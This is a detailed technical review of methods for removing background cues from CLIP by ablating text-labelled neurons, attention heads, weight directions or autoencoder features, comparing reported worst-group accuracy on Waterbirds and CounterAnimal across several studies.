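No study seems to have raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by removing neurons chosen by their text labels. Gandelsman and colleagues' 2024 work does not test on Waterbirds or report worst-group accuracy. *From Weights to Concepts* uses text labels to remove background information on Waterbirds, but it removes directions inside attention heads rather than neurons.

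The closest success with labelled neurons is in an image classifier rather than CLIP. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading words. MILAN, the paper's labelling method, described 300 of the 1,024 neurons it examined as responding to text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points.

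The researchers had used misleading images to decide how many neurons to remove. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. Ranking all neurons the same way, regardless of label, and removing the top ones gained less than one point, so the labels helped find the right neurons. But these gains are in average accuracy, and the classifier had learned the cue from a small dataset built to contain it.

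*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes a related use of neuron descriptions. An AI agent called MAIA searched the last layer of another ResNet18, also an ordinary classifier and not CLIP, for neurons that identify a dog's breed regardless of the background.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to remove background information from a CLIP ViT-B-32. It compares the model's own neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of relatively few directions from a large set. The autoencoders expanded each token's 768 entries into 49,152 features. The "neurons" in this comparison seem to be those 768 entries of the residual stream, not units in the MLP steps.

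Joseph and colleagues used activations rather than text to choose which units to remove. They divided the training images by background and picked the units whose average activation was at least a set threshold higher for one background than for the other. They tuned the threshold on validation images and set the chosen units to zero. In a strict version, the threshold had to give the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, the other groups could lose up to four points of accuracy.

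| Waterbirds, ViT-B-32 | Worst-group accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 22.43% |
| Neurons removed, strict or relaxed | 22.43% |
| Autoencoder features removed, strict | 24.61% (layer 2) |
| Autoencoder features removed, relaxed | 36.6% (layer 5) |

With neurons, neither worst-group nor overall accuracy changed in any of the 12 layers. This suggests that the search found no useful set and removed few neurons or none. With features, the strict rule gave 14 more correct images out of 642, and the relaxed rule gave 91 more. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the misleading cue for gender. There, removing neurons under the relaxed rule did raise worst-group accuracy slightly, from 77.78% to 80.56%, while removing features raised it to 86.67%.

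The advantage of features may come mostly from their number. When Joseph and colleagues set units in the last layer to high values, a quarter of the features (about 12,000) could together steer CLIP's output towards about 550 of 5,000 concepts, and a quarter of the neurons (192) towards about 50. On average, each neuron therefore reached more concepts than each feature.

Removing text-labelled MLP neurons might still bring an improvement. One could test this with existing tools by selecting the neurons whose texts name water or forests and replacing their second-order effects with averages. Polysemantic neurons would be an obstacle, since averaging out neuron 2914 to remove yachts would also remove information about cars. The choice of layer could also be a problem. Joseph and colleagues suggest that CLIP's early layers keep diffuse features such as backgrounds more separate from other information.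 But in a model of the same design, second-order effects are largest in layers 8 to 10, so the neurons that are easiest to label may not be the best ones to remove.

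## Removing the location heads on Waterbirds

Removing labelled attention heads has worked better than removing neurons. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues took three OpenCLIP models, removed the heads they had labelled as representing locations, and tested the models on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all three, by 6 to 25 points. The method needs no training and no labelled bird photographs, but someone has to know in advance that the background is the misleading cue.

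### Choosing the heads by hand

Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the direct contributions of every head that they had labelled by hand as "geolocation" or "image-location".

They don't list the heads they removed. Elsewhere in the paper they give three heads of ViT-L-14 a location role: L21H11, L22H13 and L22H2. They also print the top five texts for all 64 late heads of this model, which show what other heads might have qualified:

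| Heads | Top five texts | A location head? |
|---|---|---|
| L21H1, L21H11, L22H13, L23H6 | Only countries, cities and regions | Almost certainly |
| L22H2, L23H3 | Only kinds of setting, such as a park, a home or an airport terminal | Almost certainly |
| L20H6 | A city square, a village alleyway, a cathedral, the Alaskan wilderness, an airport terminal | Probably |
| L21H13 | A farmhouse, a fishing port, Liechtenstein, the Everglades, a motor race | Probably |
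| L20H8, L22H12 | Mostly places or landscapes, mixed with moods or times of day | Perhaps |
| L23H5 | Tree branches, flowing water, a meadow, a plume of smoke, spring blossoms | Perhaps not |

A reader would remove six heads under a strict definition of "location" and ten or eleven under a loose one. The most awkward case is L23H5, which responds to flowing water and tree branches. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are oceans, lakes and forests, so this head may carry the misleading cue more directly than one that responds to Seoul or Cyprus. But a reader could easily label it "nature" or "plants" and leave it in.

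Gandelsman and colleagues do not provide such lists for ViT-B-16 and ViT-H-14, so readers cannot use the paper to check the choice of heads in those models.

### A worked example

Suppose the model classifies an image of a landbird pasted onto a lake background. As before, each component adds a positive or negative amount to the score, and a positive total means "waterbird". In this invented example, the location heads add +0.40 because of the lake, the heads that respond to objects add −0.30 because of the bird, and the other components together add −0.02. The total is +0.08, so the model wrongly answers "waterbird".

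Now suppose the location heads add +0.40 for every water scene and −0.30 for every land scene. Their average over equal numbers of both is +0.05. Mean ablation replaces the +0.40 with this average, so the total becomes 0.05 − 0.30 − 0.02 = −0.27, and the model now correctly predicts "landbird".

The same removal affects other images differently:

| Image | Location heads | Object heads | Rest | Total before | Total after |
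|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.08 (wrong) | −0.27 (right) |
| Landbird on land | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.62 (right) | −0.27 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.12 (wrong) | +0.23 (right) |
| Blurred waterbird on water | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.28 (right) | −0.07 (wrong) |

The landbird on land loses more than half of its margin but is still classified correctly. The blurred waterbird was classified correctly only because of the water behind it, so CLIP misclassifies it once the heads are removed.

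The result also depends on which images are averaged. Only about 26% of the Waterbirds training images have a water background. Averaged over the whole training set, the location heads in this example would add −0.12 instead of +0.05, so every total after the removal would be 0.17 lower. The background would no longer matter, but the model would lean further towards "landbird" on all images. Gandelsman and colleagues don't specify which images they averaged for Waterbirds.

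They also describe the removal inconsistently, as mean-ablating the heads in the main text and as zeroing them in an appendix caption. In the example, zeroing would give the landbird on water a total of −0.32, which still classifies it correctly. The choice may not matter much in practice either, since Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, found no difference between the two methods in their own experiments on removing heads.

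### Location heads against random heads

Almost any change to a model can affect its worst-group accuracy. As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | Intact | Best random removal | Location heads removed | Gain over intact | Margin over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 | 5.2 |
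| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Removing the location heads worked better than removing the best random set of heads in every model. In ViT-L-14, the margin is far too large to be sampling error, because the worst group contains 2,255 images and the standard error is about one point. In ViT-H-14, the worst group has only 642 images, and the gain of 6.1 points amounts to about 39 images.

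Only part of each gain can be credited to the labels, because removing random heads also helped. In ViT-B-16, the best random set achieved more than half of the improvement from removing the location heads (6.7 of 11.9 points), and in ViT-L-14 it achieved 40%. Each figure comes from the best of five random sets, so a typical random set would achieve less.

The control is hard to judge in other respects. The paper doesn't report how many location heads there were, and if there were many more than ten, the location set had an advantage simply from its size. It also doesn't specify which layers the random heads came from. If they were drawn from all 384 heads in ViT-L-14, the control would be weak, because on average fewer than two of the ten would come from the last four layers, and the others would have almost no direct effect.

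If the random sets were drawn only from the 64 late heads, about two thirds of the sets would include at least one of the six clearest location heads. Removing a random set could then help partly for the same reason as removing the labelled set, though it could also help by shifting the balance between the two classes. A cleaner control would draw the same number of heads from the same layers and exclude any head with a location label.

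### All four groups

The appendix gives accuracy for each group before and after the removal. The last row of this table is a new calculation that weights each of the four groups by its number of test images.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
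| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Average, as printed | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Average, from group sizes | 71.7 → 77.0 | 73.1 → 84.1 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

In ViT-L-14, removing the location heads lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water by one point, or about six images, and improved it for every other group. The model classified about 640 more images correctly, and nearly 570 of those were landbirds on water.

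All three models became less accurate at classifying waterbirds on water, as in the example of the blurred waterbird. ViT-H-14 lost the most, 7.5 points. It got about 48 fewer waterbirds right on water and 39 more on land, so slightly fewer overall. Its average accuracy rose only because it did better on landbirds, which make up 78% of the test images.

Besides being misled by the background, ViT-H-14 seems to answer "landbird" too often. Even on water, where the background should help, the intact model missed 30% of the waterbirds. This bias may come from the rarity of the word "waterbird", which Petryk and colleagues pointed out, and removing location heads can't correct it.

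The group results suggest that about half of the background's effect on accuracy remained after the heads were removed. The intact ViT-L-14 was 47.1 points more accurate on landbirds with a land background than on landbirds with a water background. After the removal, the difference was 22.0 points. For waterbirds, the advantage of the matching background fell from 26.9 points to 14.3.

Heads that nobody labelled as location heads, such as L23H5, could account for some of what remains. The removed heads could also still act indirectly through later layers.

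Removing the heads from ViT-B-16 affected the two kinds of bird unevenly. The model became about equally accurate for waterbirds on both backgrounds (80.5% on water and 81.6% on land), but its accuracy for landbirds was still 36.8 points lower on water than on land. We would expect a more even improvement if the heads had carried only the background and the average had been neutral between the classes. The removal may have made the model more likely to predict "waterbird" on any image, which would help with waterbirds on land and limit the gain for landbirds on water.

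The printed averages for ViT-B-16, 76.7% before the removal and 83.8% after it, don't match its group results, which give 71.7% and 77.0% when weighted by the standard test sizes. Weighting the groups by their training-set sizes would give 91.6% for the intact model, and weighting them equally would give 72.8%, so neither explains the mismatch. Yeo and colleagues later measured an average of 72.1% for an intact ViT-B/16, so the printed averages are probably the mistake. The worst-group figures are the same in both 2023 tables.

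### The 2025 re-run

Yeo and colleagues repeated the experiment as a baseline for their own method, Locate-Then-Correct, which chooses heads without anyone reading their labels. For the baseline, they ran TextSpan on ImageNet and picked the heads by hand based on the texts, as in 2023. They tested OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes.

| Worst-group accuracy | Intact, 2023 | Intact, 2025 | Heads removed, 2023 | Heads removed, 2025 | Gain, 2023 | Gain, 2025 |
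|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 61.8% | 25.2 | 17.3 |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 58.7% | 6.1 | 8.4 |

The re-run reproduced the main finding that removing hand-labelled location heads raises worst-group accuracy in all three models. Average accuracy also rose, by 4.6 points in ViT-B, 6.2 in ViT-L and 2.0 in ViT-H. The worst-group gains for ViT-B and ViT-H were slightly larger than in 2023. However, the re-run did not reproduce the best-known result, 72.9% for ViT-L, and reached only 61.8%.

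Neither paper explains the differences, so what follows is inference. Part of the gap for ViT-L comes from the intact model, which scored 3.2 points lower in 2025. The intact ViT-H scores differed by 13.1 points. The choice of heads can't have caused these differences, because no heads had been removed. Chance can't have caused them either if both teams used the same weights, prompts and images, because CLIP would then give the same answers each time.

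Both teams probably used the same images. The re-run's code, which GitHub user wj210 published as *Debiasing CLIP*, adapts the 2023 code and uses the standard Waterbirds archive, and the 2023 averages for ViT-L and ViT-H fit the standard group sizes. The shared code also makes it less likely that the two teams split the image vector in different ways.

The wording of the class texts is a better candidate. Yeo and colleagues used "A photo of a [class]". Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a {class}" as an example template, but don't say which template they used for Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), another study that removes background information from CLIP, uses only "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Since every decision depends on the direction a − b, a small change in wording can move many images across the boundary.

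The results for ViT-H look like such a shift. Its worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher in the re-run, but its average was 7.5 points lower. If new class texts made the model answer "waterbird" more often, accuracy would rise on waterbirds on land and fall on landbirds, which are far more numerous. Separate accuracies for the four groups would show whether this happened, but Yeo and colleagues don't report them. Different weights could have a similar effect, and OpenCLIP offers more than one trained version of some model sizes.

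The remaining 7.9 points of the ViT-L gap are the difference between the two gains, and may come from the choice of heads. Yeo and colleagues point out that hand labelling is subjective and that evaluators may disagree. They don't list their location heads either. A difference of this size wouldn't be surprising if, for example, one team removed six heads and the other removed eleven. The two teams may also have used different images for the averages.

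### Whether the labels name the right cue

In the re-run, Yeo and colleagues also tested whether location heads carry the cue that misleads CLIP on Waterbirds. They had the models classify the background instead of the bird, and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers.

In ViT-L, the top head was L22H2, one of the three that Gandelsman and colleagues had labeled as location heads. This supports their choice and suggests that a head for kinds of setting matters more here than a head for countries and cities. In ViT-B, the top head was L11H6. Its texts describe the Namib Desert, the Alaskan mountains, Monaco, the Everglades and a view of a coast, so a reader would probably label it as a location head too.

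In ViT-H, the top head was L28H11, and its texts are much less helpful: "A bamboo", a baby, Italian vineyards, "Blurred boundaries" and a soap bubble display. The first text does match part of the cue, since bamboo forest is one of the land backgrounds in Waterbirds, but most readers would call this head unclear and leave it in. If both teams kept it, that could help explain why ViT-H gained least in both experiments.

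### CounterAnimal

Besides the artificial images of Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues used CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes. Its easy part shows the animals in their usual surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow, and its hard part shows them in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. The model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers reused the heads they had chosen for Waterbirds.

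| Accuracy on the hard part | Intact | Location heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 54.8% | 52.6% | −2.2 |
| ViT-L | 66.1% | 62.5% | −3.6 |
| ViT-H | 72.7% | 71.4% | −1.3 |

Removing the heads made all three models less accurate on the images with misleading backgrounds. ViT-L classified about 213 fewer of the 5,926 photographs correctly.

The paper also reports that the accuracy gap between the easy and hard parts widened, for example from 15.8 to 19.4 points in ViT-L. Adding each gap to the matching accuracy on the hard part gives 81.9% for ViT-L both before and after the removal, and the sums for the other two models don't change either. So the researchers evidently calculated every gap from the intact model's accuracy on the easy part, and the increase only reflects the drop in accuracy on the hard part. Accuracy on the easy part may have fallen just as much or more,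 in which case the true gap stayed the same or shrank.

One likely reason for the loss is that the task is harder. CLIP needs only a coarse impression of the bird to tell a waterbird from a landbird, so it can do this without much of the information in the location heads. To pick one species out of 1,000 classes, it may need details that these heads carry along with the scenery. Mean ablation of a whole head removes both, which is one reason to remove single directions inside heads instead, as *From Weights to Concepts* does.

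CounterAnimal also uses different cues, contrasting snow with grass and green surroundings with blue ones, while the researchers had chosen the heads for a contrast between water and land. In the ViT-L-14 of Gandelsman and colleagues, the top text of the seasons head, L22H7, is "Serene winter wonderland". Removing only the location heads would leave this head and the colour heads in place. The models may therefore have lost useful information about the animals while keeping much of the cue that misled them. To check this, one could test the models on the easy part again after the removal, and then remove the season and colour heads instead.

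## Choosing the heads without reading labels by hand

When people choose heads by hand, the result depends on who reads the lists of texts, so researchers have looked for rules that select the parts to remove without anyone reading them. Some of these rules still need a person to name the misleading cue, and others need labelled images in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

### Ranking components against a list of words

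In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) start with words for the cue and search for the components that match them. For "location", they use "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They call their word lists arbitrary, but the location list covers most of the scenery in Waterbirds.

Let b₁, …, bₖ be the text vectors of the k words, adjusted so that they stand at right angles and overlapping words don't count twice. If c(I) is a component's contribution for image I and v(I) is the whole image vector, the component's score is

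s = (1/k) Σⱼ corr(⟨c(I), bⱼ⟩, ⟨v(I), bⱼ⟩),

where corr is the correlation over the ImageNet validation images. A component scores high if its contribution rises and falls with the full vector along these directions. Correlation ignores size, so a component with a very small contribution can score as high as one that decides the answer.

Every component gets a score for every property, so nobody has to decide whether a head with a mixed list counts as a location head. For Waterbirds, Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted components tied to "location" but not to "bird". They ranked the components by the gap between the two scores and replaced the outputs of the top ten with their averages over the dataset.

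They also applied the method to vision transformers that have no text encoder. This takes two more steps. A program called RepDecompose starts from the final vector and works backwards through the network's recorded computation. It splits the vector at every linear step and stops at nonlinear ones, so nobody has to redo the algebra for each design. A second procedure, CompAlign, then learns a linear map fᵢ for each component i, which carries its contribution cᵢ into CLIP's joint space. Training minimises

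1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), v_CLIP) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖,

where v_CLIP is CLIP's vector for the same image and I is the identity matrix. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor direction of a component until the label described something the component barely carries.

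Translating components into CLIP's space gives only rough labels. DeiT, one of the models, has its own ImageNet classifier, so TextSpan can label its components with class names directly. When Balasubramanian and colleagues labelled the same components through CLIP's space, only 18.5% of the top ten names matched exactly, and 8% matched when all components shared a single map. Rankings for a broad property agreed more closely. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared each model's "location" ranking with one based on how closely each component's match to the words followed CLIP's own, and the rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.91.

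For the Waterbirds test, they regenerated the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds. An ocean scene from the Places collection may include gulls, so pasting a sparrow onto it gives a "landbird" image that also shows waterbirds. The new version removes this source of label noise, but its results aren't strictly comparable with those on the standard images.

| Model | Worst group, before → after | Average of the four groups, before → after |
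|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% |

DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned from ImageNet's class labels, while DINO and DINOv2 learned from images alone. None of the five has a text encoder, and the paper doesn't explain how it used them to classify images as "waterbird" or "landbird". Their higher starting points are therefore weak evidence of whether CLIP depends more on backgrounds.

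CLIP improved most, but its accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds shrank from about 41 points for both kinds of bird to 11 for landbirds and 7 for waterbirds, so the ten components carried most of the cue. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed hand-labelled heads from a ViT-B-16, a gap of 37 points remained for landbirds.

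The worst-group gain for CLIP was also about twice theirs (23.7 points against 11.9). The cleaner images may explain part of the difference. The word list may too, since it names the sea, forests and marshes, while many of TextSpan's location texts name cities and countries. The experiment has no control that removes ten random components, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the ranking.

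### Locate-Then-Correct

Locate-Then-Correct, the method of Yeo and colleagues, finds heads by comparing images the model gets wrong with images it gets right, using only images whose background doesn't match the bird. The model has usually relied on the background when it gets one of these images wrong, and on the bird when it gets one right.

For each image, the method computes how far every head pushes the score towards the model's answer and away from the other class. It records only the head with the strongest push. Averaging over images gives each head a share, the fraction of images on which it pushed hardest. The method then subtracts a head's share on the correctly classified images from its share on the misclassified ones. An invented example with three heads:

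| Head | Share, wrong answers | Share, right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | +40 |
| B | 10% | 45% | −35 |
| C | 40% | 45% | −5 |

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that pushed hardest at least once. Here, that is 33 points. Head A counts as spurious and head B as a class head, and the method leaves head C alone. In ViT-L, this rule selected one spurious head, L23H14.

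The method replaces the output of the spurious heads with its average and strengthens the class heads, a step that Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection. They ask GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, such as the shape of the feet. Each difference gives a pair of texts, and the difference between their vectors, scaled to length 1, gives a direction u. A class head's output z then becomes

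z + ⟨z, u⟩ u.

This doubles the part of z that lies along u. An inner product of 0.3 becomes 0.6, and −0.3 becomes −0.6, so the step only amplifies evidence the head already provides. The algorithm applies the directions one after another, so it amplifies a direction about fourfold if GPT-4o names it twice in different words.

The choice of texts matters for this step. The prompt specifies "true visual differences", but the paper's example of a resulting pair is "water background" and "land background". Doubling that direction would strengthen the background cue, unless the class heads carry almost no background information.

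Locate-Then-Correct doesn't require anyone to read lists of texts, but it needs more labels than the earlier methods. Each image in a separate set needs labels for both the bird and the background. Yeo and colleagues call this the validation set, but its size (4,795 images, 240 of them mismatched) matches the standard Waterbirds training set. In a variant, zero-shot CLIP predicts the groups, so a person only has to name the two kinds of background and, presumably, supply the correct bird labels.

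| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Location heads chosen by hand and removed | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Spurious heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps, predicted groups | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

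The full method did better than removing hand-picked heads in all three models, but most of its advantage comes from strengthening the class heads. Its removal step alone was about as good as hand-picking in ViT-B, slightly better in ViT-H and ten points worse in ViT-L. In ViT-L, strengthening alone gained 28.4 points, and also removing L23H14 added only 1.7. These results therefore don't show that the contrast between right and wrong answers finds spurious heads better than a human reader does.

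Experiments by Yeo and colleagues show that strengthening has to target the right heads. Amplifying GPT-4o's directions in the whole image vector raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy only from 44.5% to 45.2%. The background probably pushes the full vector along some of the same directions, so amplifying them there strengthens the background's evidence too. Applying the two steps to random heads did severe damage.

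Ortho-Cali, which projects background information out of the class texts, was the best method on ViT-L among those that adjust whole vectors. It reached 73.3%, 1.3 points below Locate-Then-Correct, but on ViT-H it reduced worst-group accuracy to 18.1%.

The selection is less reliable in the smallest model. When Yeo and colleagues compared wrong and right answers over all images, including those with matching backgrounds, the method failed to separate class heads from spurious ones in ViT-B, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. ViT-L kept the same heads, and ViT-H lost two points. ViT-B also lost 11.5 points with predicted groups. The largest model was more sensitive to the texts. Across three sets of texts from GPT-4o, ViT-H averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so its 71.3% in the table is fairly lucky.

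The edit can also help a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier on Waterbirds, repeating the mismatched training images about a hundred times, following a method called Just Train Twice. With ViT-L, its worst-group accuracy was 81.6%. When they edited the heads and passed the new image vectors to the same trained classifier, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.6% and average accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.6%. The classifier evidently still relied on background information that the edit reduced.

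On CounterAnimal, the photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, Locate-Then-Correct was the only method tested that didn't lower accuracy. The gains were small:

| Accuracy on the hard part | Intact | Locate-Then-Correct | Extra photographs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 54.8% | 55.2% | about 24 |
| ViT-L | 66.1% | 66.3% | about 12 |
| ViT-H | 72.7% | 73.8% | about 65 |

With 1,000 possible classes, there is no obvious pair to contrast. Yeo and colleagues used the easy photographs to find the class that CLIP most often confused with each animal, for example the arctic fox with the polar bear. They then asked GPT-4o how the two differ. CLIP's first guess for a photograph determined which differences to amplify. They reused the spurious heads from Waterbirds. The method may have avoided the losses from removing hand-picked heads because it removed fewer heads.

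### Heads that link the background to the bird

The heads that Locate-Then-Correct removes are not the ones that contributed most when Yeo and colleagues had CLIP name the background:

| Model | Head removed as spurious | Some of its texts from TextSpan | Top head for naming the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | L10H10 | A lake, farmland, a garden pond, a beach cove | L11H6 |
| ViT-L | L23H14 | Dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, boats | L22H2 |
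| ViT-H | L30H11 | A riverbank, a snowy landscape, a meadow, a beach | L28H11 |

A reader would probably call L10H10 and L30H11 location heads, but label L23H14 "animals" and keep it. Removing the heads in the last column lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the background much more than removing the spurious heads did. Removing the spurious heads also did little harm when CLIP named bird and background together, with texts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the spurious heads encode the association between background and bird.

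Captions of the images provided further support. A method called SHAP estimates how much each word in a caption adds to the match with a head's output. For the class heads, the top words were mostly bird species and body parts, and for the background heads they were "forest", "beach" and "lake". The spurious heads had both kinds, including "beak", "warbler", "bamboo" and "lake" in ViT-L.

The comparison of accuracies is weaker evidence than it seems. Yeo and colleagues picked the background heads because they contribute to naming the background, so removing them was bound to lower accuracy on that task. Removing a spurious head may have had little effect only because other heads carry the same scenery information.

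"Association" could also mean two things here. A head might detect water and push the image vector towards "waterbird", whatever bird the picture shows. Such a head would mislead CLIP but contribute little to telling water from land, which fits the results. Or a head might respond to the combination, pushing hardest when a waterbird and water appear together. This would correspond to the combination term that Peng and colleagues include in an image's score.

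The group averages could separate these possibilities. Let m(bird, background) be the head's average push towards "waterbird" in one of the four groups, and compute

m(water, water) − m(water, land) − m(land, water) + m(land, land).

If the result is close to zero, the head's contribution is a bird part plus a background part. A large value would show that the head responds to the combination of bird and background. Yeo and colleagues don't report this calculation. They found no comparable separation for gender, where the same heads filled both roles.

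Removing L22H2 from ViT-L to remove a cue also damages the model's ability to describe the scene, which a user may need for other purposes. Removing L23H14 mostly preserves this ability but corrects fewer mistakes.

### Parts of a head, labelled from its weights

All the methods so far remove or strengthen whole heads or MLP steps, except where knowledge injection amplifies chosen directions. *From Weights to Concepts* introduces SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which splits each head into 64 parts and labels them from the network's weights.

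The split uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. A head's matrix W turns a token z into

W z = σ₁⟨u₁, z⟩ v₁ + … + σ₆₄⟨u₆₄, z⟩ v₆₄.

Each uⱼ is a direction the head reads from the token, vⱼ is the direction it writes in response, and σⱼ is the strength of the connection. There are 64 pieces because the two matrices that make up W share only 64 dimensions. Leaving out layer normalization, the head's contribution to the image vector is

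Σⱼ σⱼ [Σᵢ αᵢ ⟨uⱼ, zᵢ⟩] P vⱼ,

where αᵢ is the attention weight for token i and P is the projection into the joint space. Only the expression in square brackets depends on the image. Each written direction P vⱼ is fixed, so a single set of words can describe it.

To choose the words, *From Weights to Concepts* introduces a variant of matching pursuit called COMP, for Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. In each round it picks the text t with the highest value of

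⟨r, t⟩ + λ × (average similarity of t to the texts already chosen),

where r is the part of the direction that the chosen texts don't yet explain. The second term favours words that belong together. With λ = 0, the algorithm tends to produce accurate but disjointed lists, and simply taking the nearest texts produces coherent lists that miss much of the direction. The weights of the chosen texts can't be negative.

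The candidates come from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million entries. Gandelsman and colleagues used a pool of 3,498. The paper calls its method data-free, but according to its supplementary material, the method uses images in one step. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the joint space, and the method corrects for this by subtracting an average image vector computed from the CC12M collection. It still needs no bird images or labels.

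These labels can be much narrower than those for whole heads. In L21H11, a geolocation head, the fourth-strongest direction is labelled "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". The five strongest written directions of L22H2 concern outdoor venues, function rooms, shop interiors, roads and travel, and none of their texts mentions a lake or a forest. If L22H2 carries the Waterbirds cue, as Yeo and colleagues' experiments suggest, it probably does so partly through weaker directions. Removing the whole head also removes what it contributes about shops and roads.

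A singular direction, like a principal component, has two ends, and an image can push the output towards either. COMP allows only positive weights, so its texts describe only one end. A direction labelled "forest" might have "office" or "ocean" at the other end, and the method could overlook a background direction if only the unlabelled end concerned scenery.

The last four layers of ViT-L-14 have 4,096 such directions, too many to read by hand. *From Weights to Concepts* uses the language model GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each direction's five texts relate to "background" or "location". It then sets the strength σⱼ to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher. This changes the weights themselves, so later layers also receive the altered output, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues changed only a head's direct contribution.

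| ViT-L-14 on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Equal number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control is stronger than the one in the 2023 experiment because it removes as many directions as the method does. It rules out the possibility that removing any set of this size would help. The method beats removing whole heads by 2.6 points on the worst group, so the finer split adds little on this task. CounterAnimal, where removing whole heads lowered accuracy, would be a better test of the method's precision, but the paper doesn't include it.

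Other edits with the same labels had smaller effects. Scaling each direction by its relevance to the class names raised accuracy on a set of flower photographs from 76.5% to 77.5%, and on textures from 50.1% to 50.9%. Another edit was meant to make CLIP return safe results for unsafe queries. For text queries, the share with the right safe image among the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%. Removing a direction evidently may not remove the unwanted behaviour, even when the label correctly names the unwanted concept.

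Sparse autoencoders offer even finer parts, but the rule Joseph and colleagues used to choose among the features requires a background label for every training image. The highest worst-group accuracy they reached on Waterbirds, 36.6%, came from a general autoencoder trained on ImageNet. One trained on Waterbirds reached at most 30.2%. Removing random features left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged in every layer, so the choice of features matters. However, 36.6% is the highest of about three dozen test results, from three autoencoders in each of 12 layers, and many of the others show little or no improvement.

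### Why the results don't form a ranking

The table lists what each method needs besides the model and the class names, along with its main result.

| Method | What it needs | Model | Worst group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads chosen by hand, 2023 | General images, a named cue, a reader | ViT-L | 47.7% → 72.9% |
| The same, run by Yeo and colleagues | The same | ViT-L | 44.5% → 61.8% |
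| The same, run for *From Weights to Concepts* | The same | ViT-L | 47.9% → 68.0% |
| Ranking by a word list | General images, words for the cue | ViT-B-16 | 50.7% → 74.4% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Bird and background labels, texts from a language model | ViT-L | 44.5% → 74.6% |
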